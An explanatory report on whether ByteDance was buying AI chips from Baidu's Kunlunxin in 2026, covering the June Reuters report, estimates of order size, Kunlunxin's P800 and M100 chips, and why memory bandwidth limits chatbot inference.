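# Baidu as a possible AI chip supplier to ByteDance in 2026

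## Who are Baidu, Kunlunxin and ByteDance, and what is a merchant chip supplier?

Baidu and ByteDance are two of China's largest internet companies and compete for many of the same users. Baidu, which Robin Li co-founded in 2000, runs the country's best-known search engine, develops the Ernie family of AI models and has a cloud business. ByteDance owns TikTok, the Chinese video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao, and it rents out computing power through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. In June 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was considering buying AI chips from Baidu's chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, but Reuters did not confirm a purchase.

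Kunlunxin designs the Kunlun line of AI chips and sells them, along with the hardware and software systems around them, to Baidu and outside customers. Baidu controls Kunlunxin, with a 57.67% stake according to a May 2026 headline on DoNews' *昆仑芯* page. Baidu said in a January 2026 stock exchange announcement, *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Kunlunxin on the Main Board*, that it expected Kunlunxin to remain a subsidiary after a planned listing.

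ByteDance earns far more than Baidu. It is not publicly listed, so its profit figures usually come from unnamed sources. Three people familiar with its finances said net profit fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 amid higher AI spending, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). Baidu's net profit for the third quarter was 1.4 billion yuan, or roughly $200 million, according to the company filing reported in 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026).

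### Chatbots and search

Doubao has more users than any other AI app in China. The research firm QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), a commentary on Baidu's results. Baidu reported 604 million for its main app in the same month, but the two figures measure different things. The Baidu App is a search app with an Ernie assistant inside it, and its count includes people who search without using Ernie.

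The numbers also come from different sources, but this matters less because QuestMobile's count for Baidu is close to the company's own. QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reproduced, put the Baidu App at 640 million users and Doubao at 382 million. Baidu reported 644 million for the second quarter. Its main app had 655 million users in the first quarter and has lost about 50 million since, while Doubao has grown.

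Some other sources give higher figures for Doubao. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) gives 528 million for June, based on a count by the data firm Xsignal that combines app users and website visitors.

How often people use a chatbot is a better guide to how much computing it needs. In September the average Doubao user opened it 72 times, against fewer than 20 times for Ernie, according to the QuestMobile data in 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Multiplying 72 by Doubao's 419 million users gives about 30 billion uses a month, or a billion a day. This is a rough estimate, not a published statistic, but it fits with the 200 million daily users that TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) reported in September, since each would be using it about five times a day.

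Daily users of Baidu's Ernie assistant rose 83% in the year to June 2026, according to company publicity in 财经网's *百度文心助手推出任务引擎2.0，日活用户同比增长 83%，日均对话轮次增长超 2 倍* (2026), but without a base figure we can't tell how large the assistant is. Doubao's uses per person fell 6.1% between June and September. Still, Baidu is the one trying to catch up. The headline of IT之家's *百度 2026 Q2 业绩会实录* (2026), an account of Baidu's August results call, describes Ernie as returning to the first tier of AI, which implies that it had dropped out.

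The two companies also price their chatbots differently. In June ByteDance introduced paid versions of Doubao at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, while Baidu kept Ernie free, according to *原生AI入口分流* (2026) in the column 字母榜.

Baidu's contest with ByteDance extends to advertising, Baidu's oldest source of income. Its revenue from online marketing, mostly search and feed advertising, fell 22% year on year to 11.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Baidu blamed a difficult economy, changing competition and its own decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of advertising income for now. 快马财媒 puts more weight on people taking their questions to Doubao and similar apps. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) gives this explanation some support. It reported that search engines lost both users and time per user over the year to June, while the combined audience of dedicated AI apps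 grew 85% to 499 million. These figures show a shift from search engines to AI apps, but not how much of Baidu's lost advertising went to ByteDance.

### Cloud computing

A cloud company owns data centres and rents their use to others. AI customers can rent computing power alone or pay to send requests to a model the company runs. Providers usually price the second service by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Volcano Engine and Baidu AI Cloud sell both services.

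ByteDance is ahead of Baidu in most of the published rankings, though neither company leads the market overall. The research firm IDC valued China's AI cloud market at 68.4 billion yuan in 2025, with Alibaba holding 29.7%, ByteDance 14.7%, Baidu 8.2% and Huawei 7.9%, according to 新浪财经's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* (2026). In IDC's ranking of paid access to language models for the first half of 2026, Alibaba had 46.6%, the model developer Zhipu 10.6% and ByteDance's Volcano Engine 10.2%, with Baidu outside the top three, according to 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* (2026). Volcano Engine also took 45% of the small market for AI systems in car cockpits, worth 710 million yuan in the same half-year, with Baidu behind Alibaba, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026).

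Baidu does better with institutional customers. In company publicity published by 财经网, *IDC ：百度智能云位居中国零售信贷决策工具市场份额第一* (2026), Baidu claims that it won more tenders than any other Chinese cloud company in 2025 and early 2026, by number and by value, and that it has more than 800 financial institutions as customers. Tenders cover only part of the market, which may be why Baidu can lead in tenders but trail in IDC's totals.

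The part of Baidu's cloud that matters most here is its GPU cloud, which rents AI computing power by subscription. Its revenue rose 191% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. AI cloud infrastructure as a whole, the line in Baidu's accounts that includes it, brought in 8.2 billion yuan that quarter, up 94%. (One should not set this beside IDC's shares. An 8.2% slice of IDC's market comes to about 5.6 billion yuan for the whole of 2025, and Baidu booked 4.2 billion in the third quarter of that year alone, so the two are evidently drawing the boundary in different places.)

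ByteDance is moving in the same direction. According to *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026), it is bringing Doubao, its workplace software Lark and Volcano Engine under a more unified strategy for business customers, and its large-model business has reached annualised revenue of $4 billion. Both companies therefore need chips for their own products and more to rent to customers.

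### What the chips do

Running a neural network means repeatedly multiplying and adding a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for this arithmetic. It performs thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor can. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best-known kind.

Data centres install these chips on cards, which are circuit boards that each carry one or more chips, and the industry usually counts shipments in cards. Chinese makers shipped about 1.65 million cards in China in 2025, according to IDC figures in *AI时代，百度终于押对了？* (伯虎财经, 2026). Baidu also counts Kunlunxin's deliveries in cards, and *百度高管回应昆仑芯上市进展* (刘, 2026) reported deliveries ranging from a few dozen cards to tens of thousands.

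The cards are used for training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of data, and a program gradually adjusts the model's parameters to improve its output. This ties up many chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer costs far less than a training run, but the total cost grows with every user and every question. Robin Li said in November 2026 that demand for computing used to come mainly from training and now comes from both, and that he expects inference to drive demand for AI chips in the long run, according to 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), a sponsored article. Li has an interest in this forecast because Baidu sells chips and cloud services for inference, but it is plausible given that Doubao is used a billion times a day.

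Inference depends heavily on memory speed and capacity. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle if the memory is slow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by placing stacks of memory chips right beside the processor and joining them to it with a very wide connection. Baidu's latest base model, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, has 280 billion parameters, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the parameters alone would fill 280 gigabytes, and the system also needs memory for each conversation. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, but the rest must still be accessible.

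Most single cards do not have that much memory, so operators split a large model across several cards, which must then constantly exchange results. Ordinary network cables are slow for this. The industry therefore builds supernodes, which use fast links to make dozens, hundreds or more AI chips work as one large machine. Baidu presented a 1,024-card supernode called Tianchi in November 2026 and plans to offer it commercially in 2027.

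Kunlunxin designs chips but does not manufacture them. It needs a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and a memory manufacturer. US export controls require a licence to supply certain chips, memory or chipmaking services to China, so they limit both which foreign chips ByteDance can buy and how Kunlunxin can get its own chips made.

### In-house chips and merchant chips

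An in-house chip is one that a company designs for its own data centres, usually to save money. Li has said that a chip from another company cost Baidu $10,000, while one of its own cost 20,000 yuan (a little under $3,000), according to 伯虎财经. It is unclear whether the lower figure includes the years of design work. A company has to pay for that work however few chips it makes, which is one reason to look for outside buyers.

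A merchant chip supplier, such as Nvidia, sells chips to outside customers, including competitors of its parent company if it has one. Kunlunxin began as an in-house project at Baidu and now supplies both Baidu and outside customers. Selling to outside customers creates conflicts that supplying Baidu alone did not.

If a card costs 60 yuan to make and sells for 100 (invented numbers, ignoring tax and overheads), the profit is 40 yuan. When Baidu buys the card, that profit just moves within the group, apart from the share belonging to Kunlunxin's other shareholders. If ByteDance buys it, all 40 yuan comes from outside the group. Baidu owns 57.67% of Kunlunxin, so about 23 yuan of ByteDance's money becomes profit for a company it competes with in chatbots and cloud, and the other 17 goes to the other shareholders. *昆仑芯IPO，该轮到百度挑队友了* (2026), from the column 超聚焦, makes the general point that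 AI chips have high margins, so a company that buys them every year keeps adding to its supplier's profits.

While cards are scarce, Baidu cannot use a card sold to ByteDance for Ernie or rent it out through its GPU cloud, and that card may make Doubao faster. Baidu therefore has to weigh its 23 yuan against both the income its own cloud would have earned and the help it gives a rival. Kunlunxin's other shareholders don't have this concern, because their Kunlunxin shares give them no stake in Baidu's cloud. They would sensibly want the cards to go to whoever pays most.

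A buyer in ByteDance's position would worry about which customers get chips first in a shortage. It would also have to tell its supplier how many cards it wants and when, and probably something about how its models run, since software usually needs tuning for a new chip. All of this information is useful to a competitor. Switching suppliers is also expensive once the buyer's engineers have done the tuning. Contracts can reduce some of these risks, for instance by fixing delivery dates or keeping the customer's information from the parent company, but they offer limited protection when there aren't enough chips for every customer.

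However, Baidu also has a reason to treat outside customers well. 超聚焦 argues that orders from a company like Tencent or ByteDance would turn Kunlunxin from an internal Baidu asset into a chip company that outsiders had tested and accepted. If that is right, treating such a customer badly would lose Baidu more than that one account, because other prospective buyers would hear about it.

Huawei and Alibaba, which also supply chips in China, have the same conflict because they compete with Volcano Engine in the cloud. Both shipped more AI cards than Kunlunxin in 2025, according to the IDC figures in 伯虎财经. Cambricon, which shipped about as many as Kunlunxin, is a specialist chip company without a large cloud business.

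## What was reported in June 2026, and did a deal follow?

On 15 June 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance was in talks to buy AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company that designs GPUs, and was also considering chips from Kunlunxin. No public report since then appears to confirm a sale by Baidu. According to the latest news of its plans, from early December, ByteDance is buying from Huawei and Cambricon and investing more in its own chips.

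### The Reuters report

Two people told Reuters about the plans but warned that the details were not final. They declined to be named because the talks were private. ByteDance, Iluvatar, Baidu and Tencent did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the story.

The sources spoke mostly about Iluvatar. They expected it to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance during 2026, mostly for inference, as ByteDance tried to bring more users to Doubao. If the companies reached a deal, Iluvatar would become ByteDance's third major domestic GPU supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. One source said Iluvatar had until then sold mainly to government projects.

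They said far less about Baidu: only that ByteDance was considering Kunlunxin's chips and, from one of them, that Tencent was already a customer.

| What Reuters reported | Iluvatar CoreX | Kunlunxin |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | In talks | ByteDance "considering" |
| Quantity | At least 50,000 chips | No figure |
| Delivery | During 2026 | No date |
| Use | Mostly inference | No details |
| Chip model | No details | No details |
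| Price | No figure | No figure |

The story's opening sentence calls the Baidu option "a similar deal", which could mean another 50,000 chips or only that these would also be inference chips. "Considering" is also vague. It could describe ByteDance's engineers running Doubao on sample cards, or its buyers putting Kunlunxin on a list of possible suppliers. Reuters did not report that ByteDance and Baidu had started to negotiate.

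### Other coverage in June

Some later coverage combined the two parts. The page summary of ARY News' *ByteDanceto purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) describes ByteDance as being in talks with both suppliers. The headlines of DIGITIMES's *ByteDance in talks for Iluvatar, Baidu Kunlunxin AI chips* and a Chinese article from 凤凰网科技 do the same, although both articles distinguish between Iluvatar and Baidu in the text. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought that ByteDance was already negotiating with Baidu, its rival.

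The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China’s Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) was more careful, describing the Baidu purchase as a separate one that ByteDance was weighing and the 50,000 Iluvatar chips as expected for the year, not a signed commitment. It also noted that Kunlunxin would give ByteDance a fourth domestic supplier, which follows if both deals go ahead.

Three days after the Reuters report, the Chinese business news service Yicai published an account from its own industry sources. *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* (Lv and Chen, 2026) also gave the number of chips as 50,000, and added that ByteDance wanted Iluvatar's Zhikai series for inference and its Tiangai series for training. This fits with the Reuters report, whose sources said that most, but not all, of the chips were for inference.

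Lv and Chen also described how ByteDance would divide the work among its suppliers. Huawei's Ascend chips would go into large training clusters, Cambricon's would handle some of the more demanding inference, and Iluvatar's Zhikai would handle high-volume online traffic. Their article does not mention Kunlunxin. It therefore supports what Reuters reported about Iluvatar but neither confirms nor contradicts what Reuters reported about Baidu. The support on Iluvatar is limited, since Yicai's insiders could have been the same people who spoke to Reuters.

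On the same day, the South China Morning Post, citing two sources, reported that ByteDance had already "quietly bought" tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price (Liu, 2026, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*). Neither company immediately responded to the newspaper's questions.

This is hard to reconcile with Yicai's report that the two sides were still talking. ByteDance may have bought a first batch and then begun to negotiate a larger order, the talks may have ended between the Monday of the Reuters story and that Thursday, or one set of sources may have been wrong. The first explanation seems the most plausible, because a company planning to run its main chatbot on 50,000 unfamiliar chips would probably want to try a smaller number first, but no source reported this.

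Liu's article also contains the closest thing to a follow-up on Baidu. The same two sources said ByteDance was in talks with a few other domestic chipmakers, which the article did not name. Kunlunxin could be one of them, but analysts did not include it when they listed the smaller chipmakers competing for ByteDance's orders. They named Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame.

By the end of the month some writers were treating the Iluvatar order as settled. Chen (2026) is headlined *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, though its first sentence refers only to a "reported plan" that could become a significant commercial win. A DoNews commentary from the same day, *5万GPU芯片大采购背后* (2026), opens with the claim that ByteDance had announced a plan to buy the chips. ByteDance had announced nothing, and a few lines later the commentary says "if"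 the purchase goes through.

The jump in Iluvatar's share price is no evidence for the deal, though the same commentary takes it as a sign that the news was true. The shares rose 15% on the morning of the Reuters story, and Baidu's went from a loss to a gain, according to 格隆汇's market note *天数智芯拉升* (2026). Investors were reacting to the report and had no obvious way of knowing whether it was right.

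The share prices show that Iluvatar's and Baidu's shareholders stood to gain from the story. ByteDance could benefit too, since a buyer with more possible suppliers can bargain harder with its existing ones. Li Yuxuan, head of AI infrastructure technology at the model developer ModelBest, told Lv and Chen that large internet companies use several chip suppliers partly to strengthen their bargaining power. ByteDance could therefore have been sincerely considering Kunlunxin and still have got most of what it wanted without buying anything. None of this makes the Reuters report false, and nobody outside Reuters knows who its sources were.

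### The size of the Iluvatar order

The brokerage Huatai Securities estimated that Iluvatar's Zhikai chips sell for an average of 12,000 yuan, or about $1,775, according to the Reuters story. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost:

50,000 × 12,000 yuan = 600 million yuan, or about $89 million

This is very little money for ByteDance. The whole order would cost less than one day's profit, since the company's reported net profit for the first half of 2026 averaged about $110 million a day. The order would also be about 0.13% of ByteDance's capital spending for the year if that spending reached the $70 billion the company was reportedly considering.

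For Iluvatar it would be a very large order. The company's revenue for the whole of 2025 was 1 billion yuan. It shipped 45,000 cards that year, according to IDC figures in the DoNews commentary, so ByteDance alone would be taking more than Iluvatar had sold to all its customers in 2025. (This assumes one chip per card. Reuters counted chips and IDC counted cards.)

Huatai expected Iluvatar's shipments to rise 139% in 2026, to more than 100,000 chips. A rise of that size from IDC's figure of 45,000 would add about 62,000 chips, and ByteDance's order would account for roughly four-fifths of them. It is unclear whether Huatai had included ByteDance in its forecast. If it had, the forecast depends heavily on a deal that neither company has confirmed.

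Even if the order were completed, Iluvatar would be a small supplier by national standards, so "third major supplier" is a generous description. The 50,000 chips would equal about 3% of the 1.65 million cards Chinese makers shipped in 2025, and about 6% of the 812,000 that IDC attributed to Huawei.

The 600 million yuan estimate could be too high or too low. ByteDance would probably pay less than the average price, as large buyers usually do, and Liu's sources said that it had. But Tiangai training chips seem to cost much more than Zhikai ones. Zhikai chips brought in 339 million yuan in 2025, according to the DoNews commentary, which would be about 28,000 chips at Huatai's price of 12,000 yuan each. That leaves around 17,000 of the year's 45,000 cards and about 560 million yuan of GPU revenue, or 33,000 yuan per card. This figure is very rough, because Huatai's price may not be the 2025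 price and Iluvatar has other products. If it is about right, and if a fifth of ByteDance's chips were Tiangai, the order would come to 810 million yuan, or $120 million. Even that would be a cheap way for ByteDance to try out a supplier.

The June report gave neither a quantity nor a model for Kunlunxin, so the same calculation isn't possible. The sources don't apply Iluvatar's figure of 50,000 to Kunlunxin cards.

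### July to December 2026

No English or Chinese news report published between July and early December appears to describe ByteDance ordering, testing or receiving Kunlunxin chips. Nor does any appear to include a denial from ByteDance or Baidu, so the question Reuters raised in June is still open.

The Iluvatar deal is not much clearer. On 8 July, *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m* (Dina, 2026) still described Iluvatar as being in talks to sell to ByteDance, three weeks after Liu's sources said ByteDance had bought from Iluvatar. However, Dina's phrase links to an earlier article on the same website, so it probably repeats the June news and tells us little about where the talks stood in July.

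The next large ByteDance order to reach the press was for Nvidia hardware. Two people told Reuters in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards for over $35 billion in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The report did not give ByteDance's share, but the Iluvatar order at Huatai's price would be about a quarter of 1% of the total, which suggests that a deal like the one in June could meet only a small part of ByteDance's demand. The June sources had described talks with one supplier and an interest in another, while the October sources described orders already placed, although Nvidia had warned that it might not be able to fill them.

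Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on 2 December that the same three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). The companies had not settled the amounts. ByteDance plans to put more money into its own processors and to buy from Huawei and Cambricon, according to TechNode's summary the next day, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). The summary mentions neither Kunlunxin nor Iluvatar.

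Huawei and Cambricon are the two domestic suppliers that ByteDance already had in June. If Iluvatar had since become a third major one, it would probably appear with them in the summary, so its absence is some evidence that the order stayed small or never happened. The evidence is not strong, because the summary is three paragraphs long and covers spending that ByteDance is moving away from Nvidia in 2027, which would not include chips it had already bought in 2026.

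The absence of Kunlunxin is harder to interpret. A story about Chinese internet companies turning to domestic chips would probably have mentioned a large purchase from Baidu, but not necessarily a trial of a few hundred cards. ByteDance could have run such a trial without the press finding out. It has no public shareholders to inform, and if Liu's sources are right, it bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar chips before any newspaper reported the purchase.

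Iluvatar's annual report may show whether it received the reported order. Companies listed in Hong Kong have to state what share of sales went to their largest customer, even if they do not name it. Huatai forecast 2026 revenue of 3.04 billion yuan for Iluvatar, so a 600 million yuan order from ByteDance would be about a fifth of the total. A much smaller share for the largest customer would suggest that the full order did not arrive in 2026. Kunlunxin's sales cannot be checked this way yet. It applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January, as 张 (2026) recounted in *从百度昆仑芯到阿里平头哥，大厂AI芯片竞逐IPO*, and the listing was still pending in mid-November.

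## Which Baidu chips could ByteDance use, and how well do they run a chatbot?

The Reuters report did not name the Kunlunxin chip that ByteDance was considering. If ByteDance wanted tens of thousands of cards during 2026, it almost certainly had the P800 in mind, because Baidu's next chip, the M100, had not reached mass production by mid-November. The P800 can run large chatbots, but it is much harder to establish how much that costs, since nearly all published results come from Baidu or Kunlunxin.

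ByteDance may not have wanted either chip. The one report of a denial is in 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026), which reproduces a November article from the newspaper 南方都市报. The article repeats that ByteDance was considering Kunlunxin's chips, then adds that ByteDance had earlier denied any purchasing arrangement with Kunlunxin. It neither quotes nor dates the denial, so ByteDance may have issued it before or after the Reuters story. The denial also covers only purchases, so ByteDance could have been testing sample cards at the time without contradicting it.

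### The P800

Kunlunxin began mass-producing the P800, its third-generation chip, in 2024, according to 深蓝财经's *10年砸1800亿，百度终于养出一个比自己还贵的“儿子”* (2026). Customers can use it for training and inference. It has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory and performs 345 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to 快科技's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026).

TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, gives the same speed, and 128 trillion for the previous Kunlun chip. Its *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) maps the blocks of circuitry on the chip, which does not involve measuring its speed, so the figure most likely came from Kunlunxin and is not independent confirmation.

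TechInsights considers the P800 comparable in computing power to Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. 深蓝财经 describes it as a counterpart to the A800, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The A100 came out in 2020, so Kunlunxin was about four years behind Nvidia in computing power when the P800 entered production.

Memory is a stronger point. In February 2025 Kunlunxin announced that the P800 had 20% to 50% more memory than comparable mainstream GPUs, and that one machine with eight cards could run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, according to Laoyaoba, a Chinese semiconductor news site. The arithmetic supports the second claim:

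8 cards × 96 GB = 768 GB of memory

671 billion parameters × 1 byte = 671 GB

That leaves 97 GB, or about 12 GB a card, for users' conversations and everything else. Eight cards with 80 GB each would have 640 GB, too little for the parameters alone. An operator using those would need a second machine and would have to pass data between the two for every token.

Twelve gigabytes a card is not much memory for long conversations. *Unlocking 8‑Hour Autonomous Coding*, the developer website BestHub's summary of a Baidu engineering article, describes six P800 machines running the model GLM-5.0 for inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. Each machine has eight cards, so one installation of the model uses 48 cards, though it would serve many users.

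### The M100's timetable

Baidu announced the M100 on 13 November 2025. It designed the chip for large-scale inference and planned to launch it in early 2026 (Fan, 2025, *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips*).

The M100 had launched by 1 July 2026 but was not yet in large-scale production, according to 深蓝财经. Kunlunxin first showed a physical M100 in public later that month, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In September the chip entered an official catalogue of AI chips certified as secure and reliable. The certificate removes an obstacle to sales to government bodies and state-owned companies, but probably matters little to ByteDance, a private company buying for its own data centres.

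Baidu then made two statements within a week that seem to conflict. On 12 November it told its annual conference that the M100 had come to market on schedule. On 16 November it said in its third-quarter results that it expected the chip to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026, according to 第一财经's *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

Both statements can be true if "on the market" means that customers can order the chip, or that Kunlunxin has supplied small batches. The results announcement is more cautious and is the better guide for a large buyer, but it covers only when production could begin. Advanced chips usually take several months to make, package and test after a foundry starts work, so M100s would probably not arrive by the tens of thousands until 2027.

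A large order for delivery in 2026 would therefore have had to be for P800s. ByteDance could still have been considering the M100 in June, either to test samples or to buy it the following year. Reuters gave no delivery date for Kunlunxin's chips, so both are possible.

Little is known about the M100's performance. 快科技, relaying other reports, says Kunlunxin is aiming it at the same market as Nvidia's H20, an inference chip for China, and that it has slightly less memory than the H20's 96 GB. If so, it also has slightly less memory than the older P800. This could matter for the largest models. Eight cards need at least 84 GB each to hold DeepSeek's 671 billion parameters at one byte per parameter, so if the M100 has less than that, the model would need more cards. Baidu promotes the M100 as good value for money but does not appear to have published a price.

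### The M300 and the Tianchi supernodes

Baidu intends the M300 for training and running very large models that handle images and video as well as text. In 2025, Fan and other reporters gave early 2027 as the launch date, but the November 2026 coverage gives only the year. Baidu promises large improvements in computing power, memory and links between chips, but gives no numbers.

A launch date alone is a poor guide for planning purchases. The M100 launched in early 2026 and was still not in mass production more than nine months later. With a similar delay, the M300 would not be available in large numbers until late 2027 at the earliest. Kunlunxin is also developing a new P-series chip to compete with Huawei's Ascend 950, according to 快科技, and plans several chips with a new architecture for 2028.

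ByteDance could also buy complete Tianchi supernodes. An early version links each of its 32 cards directly to every other, with delays of less than a millionth of a second according to BestHub. Baidu switched on a 256-card version built from P800s in April 2026 and has announced one with 512 cards.

The 1,024-card version it plans for 2027 consists of eight cabinets with 128 cards each. People familiar with it told 南方都市报 that it would use the M300, which would make its timetable depend on that chip. It replaces copper cables with optical fibre. Small components that convert electrical signals into light sit next to the switching chips, and each can carry 3.2 terabits, or 400 gigabytes, a second. (This is the speed of one component, not the speed at which any two cards can communicate.)

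Baidu says the new supernode trains models 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor and runs them three times as fast, according to 东方财富网's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026). The announcement does not make clear whether these figures are per card or for the whole machine, so a buyer would have to ask. If they compare the whole machine with the 256-card version, four times as many cards would be doing three times the work, and each card would be slower than before. Baidu presumably means a more favorable comparison.

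The table sets out what is public about each product. A dash means that neither Baidu nor the coverage gives a figure.

| | Purpose | Arithmetic (16-bit) | Memory | Links between cards | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P800 | Training and inference | 345 trillion operations a second (press and TechInsights, probably from Kunlunxin) | 96 GB (press) | — | Mass production since 2024 |
| M100 | Large-scale inference (Baidu) | — | Slightly under 96 GB (unconfirmed press report) | — | Ready for mass production by end of 2026 (Baidu's forecast) |
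| M300 | Training and inference for very large models (Baidu) | — | — | — | 2027 (Baidu's plan) |
| Tianchi 256 | Supernode of P800s | — | 96 GB a card | — | First switched on in April 2026 |
| Tianchi 1,024 | Supernode, reportedly of M300s | — | — | Optical, 3.2 terabits a second per component (press) | 2027 (Baidu's plan) |

No row includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. This is the most important number for a chatbot.

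### Why memory bandwidth limits a chatbot

A chatbot answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the user's message and the earlier conversation. It can process thousands of tokens of this text at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token.

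Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters of one byte each and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. Suppose also that it runs on a chip that can read 1.5 terabytes a second. (These numbers are only an illustration and do not describe any Kunlunxin chip.) The fastest it can write for one user is:

1,500 GB a second ÷ 30 GB per token = 50 tokens a second

Faster arithmetic would not help. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so generating 50 tokens a second takes 3 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of what a chip with the P800's arithmetic speed can do.

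Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means generating answers for many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to each user's next token. With 20 users, the chip in the example could produce up to 1,000 tokens a second in total, while each user still received up to 50. If nothing else limited it, the total could keep growing until about 115 users, when a chip with the P800's arithmetic capacity would be using all of it.

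In practice, the notes that the system stores on each conversation limit the gain from batching. They save it from processing the whole text again for every token, but it cannot share them between users. If the notes took up 1 GB per user, the chip would have to read 30 GB of them for a batch of 30 users, on top of the 30 GB of parameters. Each user's speed would fall to 25 tokens a second and the total to 750, half of what batching would otherwise achieve.

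A claim about a chip's speed means little unless it gives both the chip's total output and the speed each user gets, because raising the speed per user can sharply reduce the total. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs MI325X*, an independent benchmark, measures this trade-off on Nvidia's B300. At 39 tokens a second for each user, one chip produces 4,073 tokens a second in total, enough for about 104 people. At 60 tokens a second for each user, the total drops to 1,976, enough for about 33 people, and the cost of a million tokens roughly doubles, from $0.16 to $0.33.

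The dense model in the example is simpler than most large chatbots. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few of these groups for each token. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model with 280 billion parameters that uses 14 billion for each token. With one byte per parameter and the same invented bandwidth, it could give a single user about 107 tokens a second, twice as many as the dense model, despite being nine times larger.

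This advantage shrinks with batching, because different users' tokens need different experts. Each layer of the Baidu model uses 10 of its 512 experts for each token. If the experts were chosen at random, the chips would have to read about 63% of them to process one token for each of 50 users. The entire model also needs at least three P800s at one byte per parameter, and realistically more, so the speed of the links between the chips also matters.

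The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, less than half the P800's figure, but reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, according to 快科技. At that rate, the dense model in the example could write up to 133 tokens a second for one user. Without a bandwidth figure for the P800, we can't tell from its higher arithmetic speed whether it would write faster than the H20.

The P800's arithmetic speed should at least help with prefill, the stage in which a chatbot processes the user's message. Some operators, including Baidu, run prefill and reply writing on separate groups of chips. If the P800's memory proved slow, ByteDance could in principle use the chip only for prefill and use other chips to write the replies, though no report suggests that ByteDance has considered this.

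### Evidence from training

Baidu has used P800s to train several large models, of which Ernie 5.1 is the best known. In the first quarter of 2026, Baidu trained what 深蓝财经 calls an important version of Ernie 5.1 on a cluster of only domestic chips, with an effective training rate of 97%.

This rate is normally the share of time a cluster spends making progress rather than waiting for repairs or repeating work lost in a breakdown. In a 30-day run, 97% would mean losing about 22 hours. That is a good result, because parts fail often in a cluster of thousands of cards, and one failure can stop the whole run. But the rate only measures reliability, so a cluster of slow chips could reach 97% and still take twice as long as a faster one.

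The training run may also have been smaller than it sounds. Baidu trained several models of different sizes together and then extracted Ernie 5.1 as one of the smaller ones, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*. The 97% could apply to the original run, to the later work on the extracted model, or to both. The original run would be a much more demanding test.

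*Qianfan-VL* (2025), a paper on Baidu's vision and language models, describes training models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on more than 5,000 P800s, using 3 trillion tokens of data. The developers started from two open model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which they first had to adapt to the chip. They report a scaling efficiency of over 90%, meaning that 5,000 cards did at least as much work as 4,500 would have done if connecting them caused no slowdown.

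The paper attributes part of this to the chip's design. On an ordinary GPU, sending data to other chips and multiplying matrices compete for some of the same circuits. The P800 has separate units for each, so it can work on one block of data while fetching the next. The developers used this to cut the time for one common combination of the two operations by 40%. Large chatbots spread over many cards also send a lot of data between chips, so the design should help with inference as well.

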